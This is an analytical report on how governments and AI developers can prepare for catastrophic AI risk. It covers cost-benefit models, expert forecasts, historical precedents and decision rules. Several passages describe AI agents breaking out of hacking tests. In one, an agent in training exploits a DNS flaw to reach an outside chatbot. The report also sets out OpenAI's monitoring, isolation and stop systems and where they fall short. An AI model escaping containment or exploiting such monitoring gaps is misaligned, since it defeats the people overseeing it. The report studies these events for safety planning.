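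In the detailed version of the model, the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade is 1% without any spending to reduce it. Half of this risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across them. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

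If the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and everything else stays the same, the best amount to spend in the model falls from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. No available method can tell those two risks apart, so the model can't be used to determine how much a government should spend.

The largest figures also fail a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. With the full cost included, the main example would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

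That result depends on a pessimistic guess about how much early spending reduces the risk. In the main example, spending 1% of GDP for one year removes only about 0.7% of the reducible risk. If the same spending removed 10%, each person would pay $850 for a benefit worth $5,000. The first measures might well be this effective, because people usually start with the cheapest and most useful ones, but Jones had no data on this, so he tried a wide range of values. The case for large spending therefore depends as much on how well preparation works as on how big the risk is.

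## What is the evidence that preparation works?

The evidence on how well people can prepare for an AI catastrophe comes from experts' estimates of how much safeguards would help and from the record of other dangers, such as computer failures and pandemics. This evidence is indirect because no one can compare worlds that prepared with worlds that didn't.

### Forecasts for biological safeguards

The most specific estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.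 Some other AI abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

To find out how much safeguards would help, the institute used a different assumption, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert then put the risk at 1.25%, but only 0.4% with two sets of safeguards in place:

- The most advanced models would have to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and companies would protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules).
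- Major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders.

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily think that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

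AI gained some of the abilities years earlier than forecast. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached the level the institute specified for long written questions about creating biological threats.

If the experts had correctly predicted their own reactions, o3's result should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The groups and questions were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people may be poor at predicting how new information would change their minds. The 0.4% figure depends on the same kind of prediction.

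Parry's forecasters put the risk at 1.3% if half the novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the laboratory trial, close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey. About 5% succeeded in the actual trial, so the experts were judging safeguards against a much worse situation than existed in mid-2025.

The 0.4% estimate also depends on governments and companies adopting both sets of safeguards and making them work. Keeping the most advanced models proprietary would help little if a downloadable model with the same abilities appeared a year later. That would leave only the DNA checks, whereas the 0.4% estimate is for both sets together.

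### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a much wider range of dangers. Its 272 experts used the Delphi technique, revising their answers over up to three rounds in late 2025. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each AI risk they knew about, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". These are practical, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments to reduce the risks. The table gives the average answers for five of the 24 risks.

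| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The estimate for each of the 24 risks stayed above 5% even with mitigations. But these estimates include events smaller than a global catastrophe, because the survey's threshold was only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy also counted. One expert might have been thinking of a pandemic and another of an expensive software failure. The risks also overlap, so adding up the percentages would count some disasters several times.

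The fall from 21.5% to 12% reflects what the experts believed, not an observed effect of any safeguard. The instructions described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so each expert could imagine a different set of policies. The researchers did not ask which measures would work. The same people gave both estimates, so anyone who thought the mitigations would achieve nothing had to give the same figure twice.

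The largest proportional fall was for competition, which is odd because experts also named competitive pressure as a reason companies neglect safety. Perhaps this is because the question assumed that companies and governments were making a serious effort to reduce the risks. To do that, they must already have overcome some of the pressure to cut corners.

### Would anyone take the measures?

An American panel was much less sure that governments would act. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study by the research organisation RAND in which 24 US experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they had grown more sceptical about feasibility by the last round. They saw the most promise in voluntary safety standards and in incentives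 to find and disclose risks, and the least in mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

A measure that would reduce the risk can still rank low if it is unlikely to be adopted. Mandatory audits, for example, might work well but rank low because Congress probably won't require them. Voluntary standards have the opposite problem, since they are easy to adopt but also easy to abandon. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces it. It adds that developers set very different danger thresholds for their models, and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

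If companies and governments were as likely as not to make the effort described in the larger survey, its two estimates for dangerous capabilities would combine into a risk of about 17%. But RAND's panel answered in January and February 2025, and the politics of AI have changed since then. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which was far from a comprehensive policy but showed that federal officials can act quickly.

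### The year 2000 computer problem

Past dangers offer evidence about both what people expected of preparation and what it achieved. In the late 1990s, many computer programs still stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people feared that failures would spread between systems and cause severe economic damage. Preparations cost about $300 billion worldwide according to *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* (The Conversation), and perhaps as much as $500 billion according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

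Both successful Y2K repairs and a false alarm would have led to few computer failures, so the best evidence comes from places that did less to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no evident computer failures, and neither did most of the small businesses that had not prepared.

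Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that, for most systems, fixing problems as they appeared would have been enough. He also thinks people could have known this in advance. The consulting firm Gartner had predicted that 35% of the failures would happen during 1999, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. There were no reports of failures in critical systems that year, so there was little reason to expect many in 2000.

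Defenders of the Y2K repairs point out that software companies distributed their fixes worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing. US senator Bob Bennett, who chaired a special committee on the problem, said the press had underreported trouble overseas because people were too embarrassed to talk about it (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Quiggin replies that if other countries could rely on fixes made elsewhere, Australia should have considered doing the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

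Both sides may be right about different parts of the spending. Somebody had to write the fixes that protected Italy, but not every organisation had to check every lift and fax machine. The comparison is evidence for repairing shared software and critical systems, and against much of the other spending.

Waiting for failures before fixing them makes sense for many everyday AI faults, such as a chatbot that gives customers the wrong opening hours, but not for a disaster that nobody could reverse. The year 2000 problem was unusually easy to plan for because the fault and its date were known.

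The case does show why institutions sometimes spend too much on safety. An official who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for any failure. An official who recommended checking everything was protected whether or not the checks were needed, because a quiet New Year could be cited as proof of success. Government agencies may face similar incentives over AI. AI companies, which compete to release products first, often face the opposite incentives.

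### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, is a much clearer example of successful preparation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty they strengthened several times until it ended nearly all production of these gases. The amount of CFCs in the air has since fallen, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

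This evidence is strong because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without the treaty. In a simulation of that scenario that NASA scientists and their colleagues published in 2009, the world lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. No one can do a similar calculation for AI, because no equations predict what an unregulated AI industry would do.

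The ozone problem was also easier to solve than AI risk. A fairly small number of companies made the gases, they could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure the results in the atmosphere. AI has no obvious substitute, and a dangerous model looks much like a useful one. The ozone case is more relevant to when to act. Governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic hole, then tightened it as the evidence improved, so they could begin with limited measures instead of choosing between a complete ban and doing nothing.

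### Did preparedness scores predict Covid-19 outcomes?

Pandemics resemble AI more closely in some ways, because nobody knows what form the next one will take, and the damage depends heavily on how people respond. Covid-19 also provided an unusual test of preparation, because it began to spread just after the Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019. The index scores countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

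*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), the largest test of preparedness scores, compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as age and wealth. It found no meaningful link between 12 measures of preparedness and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. But infection rates were lower where people had more trust in each other and in their government. If this link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

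Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend the scores in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, partly by arguing that well-prepared countries find and record more of their cases and deaths, which makes them look worse than they are. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) supports this argument. The objection is good against studies that used official counts, but weaker against Bollyky's, which used estimates corrected for undercounting.

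The apparent effect of preparation can also depend on when researchers measure it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had lower death rates (−0.55).

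More recent work suggests that the scores partly measure wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal level, in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer excess deaths than emerging ones, and the link was weaker within each group. Only two of the index's six parts had a clear link with excess deaths in 2021: early detection and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public trust in government. The study left out many poorer countries, and it used the 2021 edition of the index, so it is not a pure test of predictions made before the pandemic.

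More basically, Stoto and his colleagues point out that the scores exist to find gaps, not to predict deaths. A country with no laboratories cannot test for a new virus, but having laboratories doesn't guarantee that its leaders will use them well. The poor predictions therefore show that listing a country's plans and facilities is a poor way to judge how it will do in a crisis, not that preparation is useless.

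The same caution applies to AI companies' safety policies and governments' new AI institutes. Asking how quickly an organisation would notice a problem may be more informative. OpenAI had safety policies in July 2026, but it was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad considered Britain one of the best prepared countries in the world for a pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concludes that the country was badly prepared. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. The government had meant the strategy to be adaptable to other diseases, but abandoned most of it almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

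The strategy assumed that the virus would inevitably spread. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or about 837,500 people in Britain in 2020. Planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. They did not consider suppression, which means reversing the spread of a virus, and they had no test-and-trace system that the country could quickly expand. Mengesha and colleagues add that the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

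So the planners had prepared for the wrong disease and set too modest a goal. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that the goal was by far the bigger mistake. He had an interest in blaming a plan he had inherited, although he had been responsible for it since July 2018. But the inquiry also lists the failure to consider prevention among the strategy's major flaws, and a plan to manage hundreds of thousands of deaths would have been a poor one even for a severe influenza pandemic.

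AI plans could fail in the same way. A government that had prepared only for terrorists using chatbots would have had little ready for the break-outs of 2026, in which nobody had told the agents to attack. People can prepare for many scenarios at once, though, and even a plan for the wrong event can include useful parts. Hallett found nothing wrong with the 2011 strategy's objectives, which included limiting harm to health, society and the economy, but the government had not worked out how to achieve them against a different disease.

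### How preparation can backfire

A plan that merely fails leaves people where they would have been without it. Some preparation could leave them worse off.

Britain's reputation for readiness is an example of false confidence. Ministers who believe that the country is well prepared have little reason to ask what is missing, and Hallett found that advisers were prone to "groupthink" and faced too little challenge from outside. AI companies can make the same mistake, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap in screening for dangerous content suggests. The remedy is to keep the safeguards, test them regularly and let outsiders look for faults. Organisations avoid this partly because it costs money and can be embarrassing.

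Testing can itself be dangerous, since the break-outs of 2026 began in hacking tests. Before the year 2000, many attempted repairs also introduced new bugs, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Even so, the AI incidents did limited damage and revealed weaknesses in models and test environments that people could then fix. Without the tests, the same weaknesses might have come to light later, in more capable systems. This defence of testing holds only if companies seal their tests properly from now on.

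Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risks. If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident each time an AI agent does a dangerous task, but people respond by giving agents twice as many of these tasks, the expected number of accidents stays the same. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in this way. Later research on seat belts mostly found that any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit.

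The effect could be larger for AI, because companies often treat safeguards as permission to go further, as Anthropic did when it said it had no need to pause its most capable models. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work as well as the company thinks, but if they don't, the company will have taken on more risk because of them. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting the total risk a company may create, but it would need a way to measure that risk.

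Safety research can also speed up AI progress. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which brought in customers and investment. Suppose a safety project lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% but also brings powerful systems forward by a year, leaving less time for other safety work. The project does more good than harm only if losing that year adds less than one percentage point of risk.

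Nobody knows which of these is more typical. Defenders of such research reply that companies would have found ways to make their models useful anyway, and that some safety work does little to improve capabilities. Checking DNA orders, for instance, doesn't make any AI model more powerful. When safeguards seem equally effective, this is a reason to prefer the ones that don't speed AI up.

Finally, restrictions can concentrate power. The biological safeguards that experts rated highly included a ban on releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download, which would leave the most capable AI under the control of a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Smaller companies may also struggle to pay for audits and licences that large ones can afford. Many experts regard concentrated power as one of the most serious dangers of AI, so a safeguard against one catastrophe could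 make another more likely.

The larger Delphi survey gives some reason to think this is avoidable. Its experts expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the risk from concentrated power too, although they might have answered differently about a ban on downloadable models. Some measures, such as vaccine stockpiles and better computer security, give nobody control over AI. RAND's study favours legal protection for researchers who look for dangers in AI systems, which would make powerful companies easier to scrutinise. Bans and licences need stronger justification, because the officials and companies that gain power from them may want to keep it after the danger has passed.

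## How can governments and developers prepare without an agreed probability?

Governments can't pay for every useful safeguard, so they usually rank dangers and prepare most for those that are both likely and damaging. This works for floods and power cuts, but it requires a probability for each danger, and there is no agreed probability for an AI catastrophe.

### Where risk ranking struggles

Britain's ranking is a detailed example. The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July and explains the method in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each of 87 risks, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood score covers the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for other risks. A pandemic of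 an unknown disease gets 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance, and 5 for impact.

An AI catastrophe would be hard to place on these scales. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 0.08% chance of one by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. On the British scale, 0.08% gets the lowest likelihood score, while 1% is on the boundary between 2 and 3. On the impact scale, a national power cut already gets the top score of 5, so human extinction couldn't score any higher.

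Planning only five years ahead can also lead officials to underestimate a growing danger. If an annual risk of 0.1% doubles every five years, the total risk is about 0.5% over the first five years but 14% over 25 years. If the necessary safeguards take ten years to build, officials who consider only the first five years may start too late.

Some dangers may never be scored. Under an older internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of an event happening in the next year. For attacks, they could instead rely on evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry one out. They could exclude a risk because it was too improbable or because there was too little evidence to assess it, so a poorly understood danger could be treated like a trivial one. Mengesha and colleagues criticise this threshold and the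 two-year horizon, although the horizon now applies only to deliberate attacks.

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers AI and 25 other such risks, including climate change. The government considered probability-based methods less effective for these problems, so it used scenarios and mapped how the risks affect one another.

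British officials must still show how AI could make sudden emergencies worse, and the government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. Plans for a new disease would be useful whether or not someone had used AI to create it, but they would be much less useful against an AI system that nobody could shut down. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that all risks were under review and noted that AI was among the chronic risks.

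RAND ran into the same difficulty in 2024 when it assessed global catastrophic risks for the US government. It found AI too uncertain to say how much the risk was changing.

### What a decision needs

A decision often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cause losses of 1,000 units. If the risk is *p*, the safeguard prevents an average loss of 500*p*, which exceeds its cost whenever *p* is above 1%. Someone who is confident that the risk is above 1% can therefore justify the safeguard without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

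The choice is harder when credible estimates fall on both sides of 1%. The table shows what happens if they range from 0.1% to 10%. Regret is the expected cost of a choice minus the expected cost of the best available choice.

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 5 + 50 = 55 |
| Expected cost of not acting | 1 | 100 |
| Regret from acting | 4.5 | 0 |
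| Regret from not acting | 0 | 45 |

The largest regret is 4.5 for acting and 45 for not acting. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is acting.

Someone who wants to use probabilities can ask how sure they would have to be of the low estimate to justify doing nothing. If the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, and preparation is worthwhile above an average risk of 1%, they would have to be about 91% sure of the 0.1% estimate, because 0.91 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 10% is roughly 1%. Many people who think the risk is probably tiny would not be that sure.

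The calculation also needs an estimate of how well the safeguard works. If the safeguard removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, it would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 10%. Better evidence about safeguards can therefore settle a decision even when estimates of the risk don't get more precise.

### Objections to the usual rules

Choosing the option with the best expected value means weighting each outcome by its probability. Critics object that nobody has a reliable probability to use, and this is the main dispute over using such numbers in policy. People also disagree about the size of the loss. If someone counts the lives of all future generations and puts the loss at a million units instead of 1,000, the same safeguard is worthwhile at any risk above 0.001%. With a large enough loss, even a far-fetched scenario could justify enormous sacrifices, a problem philosophers call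 fanaticism.

Expected value is also easiest to defend when gains and losses average out. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses can predict its total losses well, but humanity can't offset its own extinction with better outcomes elsewhere. Defenders reply that governments make thousands of decisions about risk, and that weighing outcomes by probability usually serves people well across all of them. That is a good reason to use expected value for road safety, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that could prevent people from making any later decisions.

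Worst-case rules avoid probabilities by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but they can be extremely expensive. Suppose the government in the example could also choose a drastic measure that costs 40 units and removes 95% of the risk. At a risk of 10%, the expected cost would be 45, compared with 55 for the cheaper safeguard, so a worst-case rule would choose the drastic measure. But that measure is worth the extra cost only if the risk exceeds about 8%. At 0.1%, almost all of the 40 units would be wasted.

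Such a rule provides no clear guidance when every option could end in disaster. Holding AI back might also lead to a catastrophe, for example if a more capable system would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

Minimax regret is less extreme and would reject the drastic measure in this example, but it depends heavily on which estimates people include. In the choice between the cheaper safeguard and doing nothing, it gives the same answer as assuming the risk is halfway between the lowest and highest estimates. If estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the halfway point is about 5%, and the rule favours the safeguard. If they range from 0.1% to 1.5%, it is 0.8%, and the rule favours doing nothing. One person with a high estimate could therefore change the decision, so somebody still has to judge which estimates are credible.

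### Plans that can change

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a set of methods for cases where people can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, researchers developed the approach in the early to mid-2000s, and it has influenced American defence planning and Dutch flood protection.

Planners usually predict what will happen and then choose the best response. Under deep uncertainty, they start with a possible plan and test it against many futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with more of them, and test it again. They also agree on signposts, which are observable events that will make them revise the plan. For instance, a coastal city that doesn't know how fast the sea will rise could build a wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher one, and decide in advance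 at what water level it will raise the wall.

The earlier example shows why flexibility can be valuable. Suppose the government spends 1 unit now on staff, legal powers and equipment so that it can introduce the safeguard quickly if it gets a warning. If the risk is 0.1% and no warning comes, the expected cost is 2, only 1 more than doing nothing. If the risk is 10% and a warning comes in time, the expected cost is 56, only 1 more than acting immediately. The largest regret is therefore 1, compared with 4.5 for acting immediately.

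A flexible plan resolves the evidence dilemma only if people can detect the danger and respond before it is too late. If the risk is 10% but the chance of a timely warning is only 50%, the plan's expected cost rises to 78.5 and its regret to 23.5, which makes acting immediately the better choice under minimax regret.

### A pilot of capability-based planning

Capability-based planning applies these ideas to what a government must be able to do. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues, who work mainly at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried it on AI. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order a cloud company to shut the computers down.

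The team began by collecting scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations. In the loss-of-control scenarios, dangerous capabilities might be concentrated or widespread, the harm might be tangible or intangible, and AI might or might not already have improved itself repeatedly. The team wanted to cover very different situations, including unlikely ones, because a narrow set of scenarios produces a narrow plan. For example, American emergency planners once used a set of 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed their list of capabilities.

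The team then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or containing the computing power it runs on. They rated capabilities against the scenarios, writing down their reasons before giving scores. They asked whether a capability would meet a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

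Finally, they applied five decision rules to the same ratings. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it ... |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps without backfiring |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis without backfiring |
| Do no harm | helps, and costs the state only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps and has no realistic substitute |
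| Worst case | helps and has no realistic substitute in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

Most rules gave similar priorities, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top under nearly all of them. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, because coordination helped in many crises but was rarely enough to end one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share.

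If the result holds up, a government could start on some preparations before settling how likely a catastrophe is or how cautious to be. But the five rules were bound to agree to some extent, because they all use the same ratings and require a capability to be at least moderately effective. If the team overrated coordination, for example, coordination would tend to look good under most of the rules.

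The ratings also rest on very little evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. Rating every capability against all 28 scenarios several times would take thousands of judgements. The results also depend on which scenarios are included, even though each has equal weight. Adding more cyberattack scenarios, for example, would raise the priority of defences against cyberattacks. The method ranks capabilities but doesn't show how much to spend on them or when.

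The team also tentatively judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance, and that 12 of the 13 were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of those 12 ready, and these chances were independent, it would have a 28% chance of having them all ready.

### If-then commitments and safety cases

An if-then commitment sets out in advance what a developer or government will do if AI reaches a certain level of capability. For example, a company might promise that any model able to break into well-protected computers without help will stay on an isolated network. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that level, but someone has to be able to test for it, the safeguard has to be ready, and the company has to keep its promise even if rivals don't make the same one.

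A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already use safety cases. An if-then commitment lets development continue until a test finds something worrying, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show why it is safe to continue, including when it comes to dangers that no existing test covers. A safety case still requires judgement, because the argument might be wrong and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

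Events in 2026 tested both approaches. AI systems reached thresholds that companies had set, and they also caused trouble that the thresholds had not prevented.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

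The threshold did lead OpenAI to act. After judging on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. But the attack on Hugging Face had already happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

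OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. For the most serious alerts, the company expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Another agent got out a month later, on 20 September, according to OpenAI's own account, which is summarised in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The agent, which was in training, found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. That is much longer than the August standard allowed, if this counted as one of the most serious alerts,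 but far quicker than OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the internet. It described its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of that isolation.

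The company also has a central system that can stop research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. This is an improvement because researchers no longer have to build a stop function into every program. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene, so the system can't shorten the time people take to notice a problem or decide what to do.

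The research barriers also don't apply to every model inside OpenAI. Once a model has passed its first review, staff can let it access the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. OpenAI's own committees oversee the review decision, and a mistake could give a dangerous model much more freedom.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI has not yet produced safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft, and the paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because complex new behaviour can appear at each level of capability.

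### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had a commitment covering AI that speeds up AI research. On 5 November, METR's review questioned whether earlier models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

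If-then commitments are supposed to reduce the need for forecasts, but Anthropic's threshold covered acceleration the company either observed or expected. Including expected acceleration allows a response before the danger arrives, but it also makes the commitment harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to judge the company's expectations as well as its test results.

A company could reach the threshold without slowing down. Mengesha and colleagues note that since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. The company's worry is reasonable, because pausing alone might hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every company waits for the others, none will slow down.

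*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI later proposed shared thresholds that no company would cross without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the check. Until companies agree on both, the proposal is too vague for any of them to violate.

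### What governments did

In June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Limiting access by nationality mainly addresses misuse by foreigners. It does little to prevent misuse by people who still have access, and it wouldn't contain a model that escaped from Anthropic's computers.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, under an amendment in force since 27 July. These duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and the EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so the delay is weaker evidence about preparation for a catastrophe than it may seem. Even so, some protections for important systems will arrive more than a year later than planned,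 while AI capabilities continue to improve.

California has had safety rules for large AI developers since January 2026, and similar rules will apply in New York from January 2027. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Laws like these can make companies document and disclose what they do, but they reduce the risk only if someone can check the information and respond to it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting rules assume governments are ready to investigate and contain an incident, but their pilot suggests that governments often aren't.

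### Too slow or too much?

By December 2026, developers had made more visible progress than governments, largely because accidents had exposed weaknesses in the developers' systems. OpenAI could isolate, monitor and stop its research models better than it could in July. Britain had tested all 23 of its national emergency response capabilities that year, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, it had not named anyone to work out what capabilities would be needed across government in an AI crisis.

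People who think preparation is too slow can point out that AI time horizons now double every few months, while laws and new institutions take years. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments "to act urgently", and the company says its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution". OpenAI's concern is probably at least partly sincere, since it has accepted delays and high monitoring costs, though a company calling for rules may also hope to shape them or burden its rivals.

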